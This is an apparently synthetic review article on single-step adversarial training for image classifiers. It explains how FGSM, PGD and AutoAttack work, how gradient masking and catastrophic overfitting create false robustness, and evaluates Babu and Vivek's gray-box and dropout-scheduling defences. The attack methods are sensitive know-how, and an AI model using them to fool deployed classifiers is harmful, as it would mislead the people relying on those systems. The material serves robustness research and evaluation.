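# Single-step adversarial training and how it fails: the work of R. Venkatesh Babu and B.S. Vivek

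## Why training against a one-step attack can give false robustness

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. For image classifiers, the usual limit is the perturbation size ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers mostly set ε to 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A person barely notices a change of this size. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer makes adversarial examples during training and trains the model to classify them correctly.

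Making adversarial examples takes time. The fastest way is to take a single step along the gradient, but training on these examples often produces a model that resists that one attack and little else. R. Venkatesh Babu's lab at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore worked on this failure from 2018 to 2020, with B.S. Vivek as first author. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (Vivek, Mopuri and Babu, 2018) added attacks taken from earlier versions of the model, and a 2019 workshop paper with Arya Baburaj proposed a penalty on the training loss. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) proposed three such penalties. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) instead used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

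### The training objective and two ways to approximate it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is the change to the image. L is the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label less probability, and E is the average over the data. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel changes by more than ε. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the trainer chooses θ to minimize the average of that maximum. A model with a very small value of the whole expression would have almost no adversarial examples within that limit, but nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Training therefore has to use an approximation,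 and the result depends on how good the approximation is.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) approximates it in one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. If the loss were exactly linear, each pixel would add its change times its gradient to the loss, so the worst possible change would move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. FGSM makes exactly this change, so for a real network it approximates the worst case well only if the loss stays close to linear out to ε.

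Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π moves any pixel that passes the limit back to it. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit and recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved loss. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of 2/255. They trusted PGD because, when they ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

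That accuracy requires more computation. Computing one gradient with respect to the image takes a forward pass and a backward pass through the network. PGD with k steps needs k such pairs in sequence, and updating the parameters needs one more. Ordinary training therefore uses one pair per batch, FGSM training two and seven-step PGD training eight. In the dropout paper, Vivek and Babu timed one pass over CIFAR-10 at about 104 seconds for ordinary training, 159 for FGSM training and 820 for PGD training. PGD training thus took about eight times as long as ordinary training. FGSM training took only about one and a half times as long, presumably because that recipe typically attacks only half of each batch.

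### How a model comes to mask its gradient

The first large warning came from experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network against a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class to which the model gives the lowest probability. At ε = 8/255, the network classified 74.5% of images correctly under that attack. Under the iterative version of the same attack, its accuracy was 3.0%, hardly better than the 1.8% of a network with no adversarial training.

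In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained that when FGSM is used to approximate the inner maximum, the training objective has at least two very different kinds of solution. The loss can be low everywhere within ε, in which case the model is robust. It can also be low at the point where FGSM lands but much higher elsewhere within ε, which they call a degenerate minimum. Training minimises only the loss at the FGSM point, so it does not favour the robust solution.

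A one-pixel example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose there are two classes, so the model errs whenever the loss exceeds 0.69. Suppose also that ε is 8/255 and that only brightening the pixel can do harm.

| Loss when the pixel brightens by | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Robust solution | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
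| Masked solution | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

1. Before adversarial training the loss is a straight line. The gradient points to the right, FGSM jumps to 8/255, and it finds the worst loss in the range, 0.78. Training now pushes the loss at that point down.
2. The robust solution lowers the whole line. Its loss at the FGSM point is 0.35.
3. The masked solution bends the line into a hump. The gradient at the clean image still points to the right, but the full step jumps over the hump and lands at 0.05. By the training objective this model is the better of the two.
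4. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches a loss of 0.90 after one step and 1.60 after two. The model is wrong at both points.

This is called gradient masking. The gradient no longer leads the attack to inputs that fool the model, even though such inputs exist nearby. An actual CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the bend can make the step's direction wrong as well as its length. When Tramèr and colleagues examined the network that Kurakin's team had trained, the one-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found, compared with 19% on an ordinary Inception v3. Kurakin's network had larger gradients than the ordinary one, so a flat loss can't explain the attack's weakness.

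Adding a small random step before the gradient step raised this network's error rate under attack from 26.6% to 64.8%, higher than the 58.3% produced by two successive gradient steps. Close to the image, then, the gradient was a worse direction to follow than a random one. One-step attacks computed on this network were also weak against undefended models, so training had weakened the attack rather than made the network resistant to it. Tramèr and colleagues liken this to reward hacking, in which an agent raises its formal score in a way its designer never intended.

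Training with the random step can still give false robustness. A network they trained on MNIST's handwritten digits using the randomised attack scored above 90% under that attack but 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20).

### One failed model

Both 2020 papers from Babu's lab report the failure of a WideResNet-28-10 (a wide 28-layer image network) trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. The accuracies below, from the Vivek and Babu paper on regularizers, compare it with the same architecture under ordinary and PGD training, all at ε = 8/255. The transferred attack is FGSM computed on a different network, VGG-11.

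| Training | Clean images | FGSM, white-box | FGSM transferred from VGG-11 | PGD-20, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.75% | 28.16% | 48.46% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 94.04% | 98.54% | 78.70% | 0.01% |
| PGD | 86.30% | 53.96% | 82.67% | 47.92% |

In the first two columns, the FGSM-trained model's accuracy rises from 94.04% on clean images to 98.54% under attack, which removes about three-quarters of its errors. A competent attack cannot raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. The near-perfect score under attack is therefore not evidence of robustness.

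Kurakin and colleagues met the same oddity on ImageNet, where an FGSM-trained network scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% under FGSM. They named it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and the step is so simple and predictable that the model can learn to read the label off the perturbation. In their experiments the effect vanished with attacks that did not use the true label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it without true labels too, and suggests a plainer cause, that a step in the one-step direction can actually lower the loss. That is what happens in the last column of the one-pixel example. The two causes can coexist, and either way the score says little about robustness. (Vivek and colleagues use the term for a related symptom, higher accuracy under large perturbations than under small ones.)

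The third column also shows the masking. A white-box attacker could compute the attack on VGG-11 too, so white-box accuracy should be lower than accuracy under the transferred attack, as it is for the ordinary and PGD-trained networks. For the FGSM-trained network, however, perturbations computed on VGG-11 cause about fifteen times as many errors as those computed on the network itself. Adversarial examples still exist, but the network's own gradient does not point to them. Training did give some protection against transferred attacks, since 78.70% is far above the ordinary network's 48.46%. A reader who compared the two FGSM columns would notice the masking but still badly underestimate the weakness.

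PGD-20 shows that the robustness is false. It has the same ε and the same access as white-box FGSM, and differs mainly in taking shorter steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. It reduces accuracy to 0.01%, which is one image in a test set of 10,000. Vivek and Babu report in the dropout paper that even seven steps reduce accuracy to 0.09%. They call such a model pseudo-robust, meaning that it appears to resist attack but fails under stronger or transferred attacks. Later papers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting when it happens suddenly.

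PGD training avoids this false robustness, but it lowers clean accuracy by about eight points and takes much more computation. Mądry and colleagues had already observed that FGSM-trained networks fail under PGD at large ε. They added that at small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD, so one-step training could work in principle.

### Borrowing attacks from other models

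Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training to address the feedback loop. In ordinary one-step training, the same parameters determine both the classification and the attack, so the model can lower its loss by weakening the attack. Ensemble training takes some of the attacks from other trained, fixed networks, and the model cannot weaken those. For each batch, it randomly picks either the current model or one of the fixed networks as the source, and replaces half of the images with one-step adversarial examples from that source.

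Ensemble adversarial training worked against transferred attacks. For an Inception ResNet v2 on ImageNet, the error under the worst transferred attack fell from 34.5% with standard one-step training to 27.0%, and the model came first of 70 in the opening round of a 2017 competition with black-box attacks. The method helped little against white-box iterative attacks. In Vivek and Babu's comparison, the three ensemble-trained CIFAR-10 networks have accuracies between 81% and 84% under FGSM attacks transferred from VGG-11, but between 0.85% and 7.11% under PGD-20. Their white-box FGSM accuracy is about 60%, well below their clean accuracy, so they no longer show the most obvious symptom of masking, although most of the vulnerability remains.

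### Testing for masked gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six completely and one in part. Most of these defences masked gradients by design, whereas one-step training does it by learning, but the warning signs overlap. Athalye and colleagues list five:

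- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on its size fails to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling within ε, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned such signs into a longer checklist. They recommend using gradient-free attacks and attacks transferred from a substitute model as similar as possible to the target, and checking that doubling the number of iterations doesn't make an attack more successful. They also warn against testing only with FGSM or only with the attack used in training.

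These signs cannot certify that a model is robust. The failed CIFAR-10 model shows the second sign if FGSM is the white-box attack, but neither of the first two if PGD is, because PGD is stronger than the other attacks. The signs show that a particular attack is failing on a particular model. They can also be absent when a model isn't robust. In Vivek and Babu's results on 100 ImageNet classes, an FGSM-trained ResNet-18 has 77.10% accuracy on clean images, 40.51% under FGSM and 72.48% under transferred FGSM. The white-box attack is stronger than the transferred one, as expected, yet accuracy falls to 2.84% under PGD-20. Carlini and colleagues say that their items are neither necessary nor sufficient, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to treating the five signs as a conclusive test.

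PGD can fail too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace this to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when a model is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a model's logits (the class scores before they become probabilities) by a large constant changes no decision, yet it can leave PGD with nothing to follow. Their answer is AutoAttack, four attacks that run with fixed settings:

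- PGD with a step size that halves itself when progress stalls.
- The same attack on a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling cannot affect.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision.
- Square Attack, which queries the model and needs no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. It was run on more than 50 published models and found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two of them. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test for new defences, since an adversary who studies a particular defence may still do better. They released it in March 2020, but the two papers that Vivek and Babu published that year test robustness with PGD, transferred attacks and the sanity tests instead.

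## Attacks from earlier versions of the model, and gray-box adversarial training

Vivek and colleagues argued in 2018 that the usual test of adversarially trained networks was misleading. Researchers took the final network (normally the version with the lowest validation loss), computed adversarial examples from its own gradient and measured its accuracy on them. A network that generates weak adversarial examples passes this test even if strong ones exist. Vivek and colleagues proposed computing the attacks on earlier versions of the network, first for testing and then for training too.

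### Checkpoints as a source of attacks

A checkpoint is a copy of the network's parameters saved partway through training. Vivek and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 100 epochs (passes over the data), saved a checkpoint after each epoch and used every checkpoint to compute FGSM examples against the final network. They define two kinds of attack, which they jointly call gray-box attacks:

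- In an extended white-box attack, the checkpoint and the target have the same architecture and training procedure, and only their parameters differ.
- In an extended black-box attack, the architecture or the training procedure differs, as when checkpoints from ordinary training attack an FGSM-trained network.

In the experiments, the extended white-box checkpoints come from the target's own training run, although the definition would also allow checkpoints from a second run of the same training procedure. The attack transfers adversarial examples from a very similar model to the target, so despite its name, it doesn't use the target's gradient.

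A robustness plot shows the final network's accuracy (vertical axis) against attacks generated from different checkpoints (horizontal axis), with one curve for each ε from 2/255 to 16/255. The usual test corresponds to a point near the right-hand end of each curve. For FGSM-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), the curves have a deep valley on the left, where the attacks come from early checkpoints.

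The paper condenses each curve into one number, the worst-case performance A_w:

A_w(ε) = min over i of Acc( final network, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θᵢ, x, y)) )

Here θᵢ is the parameters of checkpoint i, and Acc is the final network's accuracy over the test set. Suppose that there are only three checkpoints, with these invented results at some fixed ε:

| Checkpoint that supplies the attack | Epoch 5 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 (final network) |
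|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final network | 52% | 71% | 93% |

The usual test gives 93%, and A_w is 52%.

A_w is a narrow sort of worst case because it uses the same checkpoint for every image, whereas a real attacker could pick a different one for each. In the example, the three checkpoints cause errors on 48%, 29% and 7% of the images. If these errors were all on different images, the attacker could fool the network on 84% of images and leave it with 16% accuracy. An attacker with the final parameters could also ignore the checkpoints and run PGD. The true worst-case accuracy can't be higher than A_w, since every FGSM example stays within ε, but it can be far lower. A low A_w is therefore enough to prove that a network is weak, but a network with a high A_w may be weak too.

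### Why earlier checkpoints make stronger attacks

Vivek and colleagues attribute the valley to FGSM training, which they think teaches the network to generate weaker adversarial examples instead of making it robust. A later measurement from the lab fits this account. When Vivek and Babu trained a WideResNet-28-10 with FGSM for their paper on regularizers, FGSM raised the loss about as much as PGD did after 4,000 training iterations, but much less after 60,000. An early checkpoint still has a usable gradient, and some of the adversarial examples made with it also fool the final network.

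Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, dispute that explanation. They found that half-trained networks produce stronger transferred attacks even without adversarial training. When attacks were transferred between two separately trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the strongest came from checkpoints between epochs 20 and 40, although validation loss reached its minimum only after epoch 80. With an iterative attack that uses momentum, at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255), examples from a fully trained ResNet-18 reduced another ResNet-18's accuracy to 15.63%, while examples from a half-trained one reduced it to 2.23%. Against GoogLeNet, a different architecture, the accuracies were 26.64% and 5.62%.

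They then repeated the test on adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. The effect appeared in FGSM-trained networks that fail under iterative attacks but not in robust ones, and Miller and Vosoughi take its absence there as evidence against the 2018 explanation. This is weak evidence, because the 2018 explanation would also predict no valley in a robust network, whose gradient isn't masked. The results for ordinary training are a better objection. If early checkpoints produce stronger attacks even in networks trained without adversarial examples, FGSM training can't fully explain the valley in an FGSM-trained network.

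Their own explanation is that at intermediate epochs, a network's gradients are more similar to those of other networks and its loss surface is less curved, so an attack is less likely to stop at a local peak that exists only in the source network. *Going Further* (2023) also links transfer to the shape of the loss surface. In its experiments, transfer peaks a few iterations after the learning rate drops, then declines as the loss surface becomes sharper. This explanation is compatible with the one based on masking, since masking also involves sharp curvature near the data. Ordinary training may produce some curvature, and FGSM training much more.

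### The training algorithm

Gray-box adversarial training puts attacks from earlier versions of the network into the training data. It works as follows:

1. From a batch of m images, replace k with FGSM examples computed on the current network, and replace another p with FGSM examples computed on one saved earlier version. The other m − k − p images stay clean.
2. Update the current network once on the mixed batch.
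3. Average the training loss over the last ten iterations. If the average has dropped by at least 0.2 since the last save, save the network. Stop saving once the loss has fallen to 0.5.
4. Every quarter of an epoch, switch to the next saved version, and start again from the first when the list runs out.

As in ensemble training, some attacks come from fixed networks, so the current network cannot weaken them. The protection is incomplete because the algorithm does not check that a version of the model is free of masking before saving it.

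The method saves versions of the model according to loss because versions that are far apart in training should produce different attacks. The loss falls quickly at first, so this rule concentrates the saved versions early in training. By a rough calculation, a ten-class network that starts by guessing has a loss of about 2.3, and saving a version at each drop of 0.2 until the loss reaches 0.5 gives about nine versions. With 100 classes, the loss starts at about 4.6, which gives about twenty. The rotation would take a little over two epochs with ten classes and about five with 100.

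Vivek and colleagues varied each setting for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Raising the required drop from 0.2 to 0.4 made the valley in the robustness plot deeper and wider, apparently because the algorithm skipped versions that would have supplied strong attacks. Stopping earlier, at a loss of 0.75 or 1.0 instead of 0.5, also widened the valley. Keeping each version in use for three-quarters of an epoch made little difference, which is useful because loading a new version takes time.

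They also had to choose among one-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues had recommended variants that aim at the least likely class or a random one, because these avoid label leaking. In the robustness plots, however, plain FGSM lowered accuracy more than either variant, for ordinary networks and for networks trained against each of the three attacks. They therefore used FGSM throughout the paper, despite the risk of label leaking.

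The main practical advantage of gray-box training over ensemble training is where the extra attacks come from. Ensemble training needs other networks, which someone must train first, so the preparatory computation grows with each network added. Vivek and colleagues note that the original ensemble experiments never used more than four. Gray-box training uses versions of the model saved during its own training run, so the only extra work is storing and loading them. In both methods, each adversarial example takes one forward and one backward pass. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that ensemble training needs less computation per batch than standard adversarial training, but a per-batch figure leaves out the training of the source networks. A developer who already has suitable networks can reuse them without further training. The 2018 paper presents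 this kind of argument for gray-box training but gives no training times.

### Worst-case performance compared

The gray-box networks have the highest A_w on both CIFAR datasets. Each ensemble entry below gives the range over three networks, each trained with a different set of source models. All figures are percentages.

| Training | CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-100, ε = 16/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 |
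|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.09 | 4.80 | 12.20 | 9.34 |
| FGSM | 44.04 | 18.58 | 56.09 | 22.87 |
| Ensemble | 35.65 to 37.43 | 14.26 to 15.98 | 53.96 to 56.11 | 31.01 to 34.84 |
| Gray-box | 65.43 | 67.41 | 79.28 | 60.81 |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, gray-box training leads FGSM training by 21 points on CIFAR-100 and 23 on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, the lead is less than one point on CIFAR-100 (70.84% against 70.04%) and about two on CIFAR-10 (89.46% against 87.08%). The lead also grows with perturbation size on MNIST, where gray-box training reaches 96.60% against 88.95% for FGSM training at ε = 0.3, and 63.17% against 2.77% at ε = 0.5.

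In the CIFAR-10 comparison with ensemble training, the ensemble networks are ResNet-34 and the gray-box network is ResNet-18, so the results don't separate the effect of the method from that of the architecture. On CIFAR-100, every network is a WideResNet-28-10 and the gap is at least 28 points, so architecture is unlikely to be the main reason for the advantage.

A larger uncertainty is that the paper doesn't specify which checkpoints the tabulated minimum covers. If it covers only those from each network's own training run, the methods face different attacks, and a method whose checkpoints all generate weak examples will get a high A_w. The usual test has the same flaw, but with one checkpoint instead of a hundred. The robustness plots partly address this concern, because they also show the gray-box networks under attack from checkpoints of ordinary and FGSM-trained networks, and Vivek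 and colleagues report no deep valleys there either.

### The missing multi-step test

The 2018 paper and its supplement report results only for single-step attacks, not for multi-step attacks such as PGD, although the paper cites Mądry and colleagues, who had published PGD training the year before. The gray-box scores therefore show resistance to single-step attacks transferred from a range of checkpoints, but not robustness to an attacker who has the final network.

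Other results from the lab show how wide that gap can be. FGSM training and ensemble training both have an A_w in the mid-fifties on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but in the lab's 2020 comparison, every network trained by either method scored below 8% under PGD-20. The architectures differ from those of 2018, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but an A_w of about 55% is clearly a poor guide to accuracy under PGD. It is unclear whether an A_w of 79% is a better one.

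On CIFAR-100, the gray-box A_w rises from 65.43% at ε = 8/255 to 67.41% at 16/255. True worst-case accuracy cannot rise with ε, because an attacker who may change each pixel by 16/255 can still use any perturbation of 8/255. The measured score can rise because FGSM always takes the full step, and a longer step can do less harm. Athalye and colleagues list a larger ε that fails to help the attacker as a sign of masked gradients, but this rise doesn't prove masking. It is only two points, the attacks come from checkpoints and not necessarily from the final network's gradient, and the score falls with ε on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

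Clean accuracy is another hint that the CIFAR-10 gray-box network is not truly robust at 8/255. Its A_w is 89.46% at 2/255, so its clean accuracy was probably at least that high. In the 2020 comparison, PGD training reduced a larger network's clean accuracy to 86.30%, while the ensemble-trained networks, which fail under PGD-20, kept about 93%. If the gray-box network were robust, it would have avoided much of the usual loss of clean accuracy, which seems unlikely. This evidence is circumstantial, and a single PGD attack on the network would be more informative.

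The lab's later papers don't include that run. In the regularizers paper, Vivek and Babu compare their methods with ordinary, FGSM, ensemble and PGD training and with TRADES, another multi-step method, but they neither test nor cite gray-box training. In the dropout paper, they cite it once, in a list of earlier defences, but don't include it in their comparisons. In both papers, they contrast their new methods with "existing" single-step adversarial training, which they describe as failing under multi-step attacks. Taken literally, that description includes gray-box training, their own 2018 method, though they never name it as an example. Vivek (2019), a master's thesis that also covers the regularizers and the dropout method, still presents gray-box training as a way to improve robustness.

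Miller and Vosoughi's experiments are relevant to why attacks generated from checkpoints are effective, but their adversarially trained networks were trained with methods other than gray-box adversarial training. Anyone could test gray-box models with PGD-20 or AutoAttack without retraining them, because the lab's repository, val-iisc's *Gray-box Adversarial Training (GAT)*, links to trained weights.

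## Overfitting to the training attack, and dropout scheduling as a remedy

Earlier work had found masked gradients mostly by examining trained networks. In their CVPR 2020 dropout paper, Vivek and Babu asked when and why the masking begins during FGSM training. They concluded that the network overfits to the single-step attack early in training, and proposed heavy dropout as a remedy.

### The loss ratio

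To follow the attack during training, they defined a loss ratio:

R_ε = (loss on the adversarial examples) / (loss on the same images without perturbation)

An attack is supposed to raise the loss, so R_ε should exceed 1. A value below 1 means the perturbation makes the images easier to classify. The developer still computes an attack for every batch, but the network no longer trains on difficult examples. In the one-pixel example from the first section, the ratio is 0.78/0.30 = 2.6 before adversarial training, 0.35/0.25 = 1.4 for the robust solution and 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 for the masked one.

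R_ε detects only an attack that has failed completely. If FGSM raises the loss by 10% when PGD would triple it, R_ε is 1.1, which looks acceptable even though FGSM is already missing most of the increase that PGD would produce.

Vivek and Babu tracked the ratio R_ε while training a small convolutional network on MNIST with FGSM at ε = 0.3. It rose at first, then dropped quickly, and was below 1 after about 2,000 iterations. They also measured the loss on a validation set of FGSM examples computed on a separate, normally trained network. This loss began to rise when R_ε began to fall. Rising validation loss usually indicates overfitting, and they interpreted it that way. Under PGD training, R_ε rose and then levelled off, and the validation loss showed no such rise.

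In the supplement, Vivek and Babu report the same rise with other validation sets. On MNIST they used examples from four other networks, and on CIFAR-10 they evaluated a ResNet-34 on examples from two ResNets and two VGG networks.

### Dropout after every non-linear layer

Dropout is a standard defence against overfitting, so it is an obvious remedy to try if overfitting causes the failure. Others had already tried it in single-step training and seen no significant gain, which Vivek and Babu attribute to where the dropout was placed. Developers usually put dropout only after the fully connected layers near the output. In the MNIST network, this means one dropout layer and none after the two convolutional layers that process the image first. When Vivek and Babu put dropout after every non-linear layer, accuracy under PGD rose far more than with the usual placement. The same dropout did not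 make the network robust when added to ordinary training, so it helps only in combination with adversarial training.

The amount matters too. With a fixed dropout probability on MNIST, accuracy under PGD peaked at 0.4. With less dropout, the network overfits to the attack. With more, it underfits, and accuracy falls on clean and adversarial images alike. The best value also varies between networks, so Vivek and Babu start high and reduce the probability during training:

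p = max(0, P_d · (1 − t / (r_d · T)))

Here t is the current iteration, T is the total number of iterations, P_d is the initial dropout probability and r_d is the fraction of training after which dropout ends. On CIFAR-10 they used P_d = 0.5 and r_d = 0.5 over 100 epochs. The probability therefore falls linearly from 0.5 at the start to 0.25 after 25 epochs and zero at epoch 50, and the second half of training has no dropout.

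The schedule has two settings to tune instead of one. On MNIST, robustness improved as P_d rose towards 0.8 and then declined. Ending dropout before the halfway point also reduced robustness. Vivek and Babu attribute this to the high learning rate early in training, which makes it easy for the network to overfit to the one-step attack.

Each training step computes FGSM examples for the whole batch, updates the network on those examples alone and then lowers the dropout probability p. Vivek and Babu's FGSM baseline replaces only part of each batch with FGSM examples, so the two methods differ in more than dropout. Using fully adversarial batches probably isn't what prevents the failure, because FGSM training with such batches also failed in later experiments.

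### How close it comes to multi-step training

The results below are for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. PGD-7 is PGD with seven steps, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation over three runs.

| Training | Clean images | PGD-7 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.04% | 0.09% | 159 |
| Dropout scheduling | 82.01% | 45.66 ± 1.26% | 187 |
| PGD | 85.70% | 47.23% | 820 |
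| TRADES | 87.20% | 50.03% | 1,558 |

With dropout scheduling, a network that otherwise has almost no robustness correctly classifies nearly half of the test images under PGD attack. Ensemble adversarial training reaches only 5% to 19% under the same attack. An epoch with dropout scheduling takes 18% longer than with FGSM training, but less than a quarter as long as with PGD training. The network also passes the lab's sanity tests for masked gradients. Adding many more steps to the PGD attack lowers the network's accuracy slightly at first and then hardly at all.

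Vivek and Babu call the performance "on par" with multi-step training. That is fair for PGD-7 accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the gap to PGD training is 1.6 points and runs vary by more than a point, but too generous elsewhere. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 3.7 points lower than with PGD training, and TRADES is better by more than four points on both measures. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, accuracy under 40-step PGD is 88.51%, against 0.17% for FGSM training and 92.08% for PGD training. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the gap to PGD training is nearly six points. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, needs a perturbation averaging 0.71 in Euclidean length on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.88 for the PGD-trained network.

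AutoAttack, which neither 2020 paper used, would very likely have given a lower accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured a drop from 45.10% under 50-step PGD to 42.80% under AutoAttack for another single-step method on a ResNet-18. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a much larger drop between the same two attacks, from 51.31% to 42.43%, for a WideResNet-28-10, the architecture that Vivek and Babu used. Drops of these sizes would put dropout scheduling between 37% and 43%. PGD-trained networks also lose accuracy under AutoAttack, so their ranking relative to dropout scheduling might not change.

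### Catastrophic overfitting and random starts

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) introduced the term "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free*. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under multi-step attack suddenly falls to around zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical case in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD and rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM.

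The remedy that Wong and colleagues proposed is simpler than dropout scheduling. It moves the image to a random point within the limit and takes the gradient step from there:

δ = Π( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) ), with each pixel of η drawn uniformly from −ε to ε

They tested it on a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Start | Step size α | Clean images | PGD |
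|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The method in the third row has slightly higher clean and PGD accuracy than dropout scheduling, with a smaller network and a stronger attack. Vivek and Babu neither cite nor test this method. The random step Tramèr and colleagues used was smaller and had a different distribution, and Wong and colleagues found it unreliable from run to run on MNIST.

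Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, so the network learns to resist only perturbations of that size. When they attacked collapsed networks with PGD, the successful perturbations tended to lie between zero and ε, as this explanation predicts.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the explanation by removing the variety from PGD training. They set every pixel of the final PGD perturbation to plus or minus ε, so that the training examples had the same form as FGSM's. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. This is strong evidence that training doesn't need perturbations smaller than ε, provided that the attack finds a good combination of signs.

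In their view, the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. Some pixels start on the side opposite the step and end up short of the limit, so at α = 10/255 the average change matches that of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. When they trained with plain FGSM at 7/255 and stopped before any collapse, accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for random starts and 36.35% for the full step.

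Random starts also delay the collapse more than they prevent it. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, random starts raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy was zero at 10/255. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), plain FGSM training collapses around epoch 30 and a random-start version around epoch 180, while PGD training does not collapse.

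### Loss of local linearity

Since FGSM relies on a nearly linear loss, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how linear the loss was. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. It equals 1 when the gradient has the same direction everywhere and is near 0 when the two directions are unrelated. In the ResNet-18 run, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch when the collapse occurred. Until then, the PGD loss never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%.

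They also produced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. They could not find such a filter in deep networks.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss equal to one minus the gradient alignment. At ε = 16/255, it kept accuracy under PGD at 28.88%, while plain and random-start FGSM training both ended at zero. Training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Keeping the gradients aligned was therefore enough to prevent the collapse in these settings, but the experiment doesn't explain why training destroys the alignment.

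Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) describe the same failure along the direction of the attack. According to *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022), they use the term "decision boundary distortion" for a collapsed network that classifies the full-size perturbation correctly but misclassifies smaller ones. This is the hump from the one-pixel example. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) shows it in a real network, where the loss after a collapse is highest in the middle of the allowed range. The two accounts are compatible because a loss that rises and then falls within ε cannot be linear there.

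### A backdoor-like shortcut

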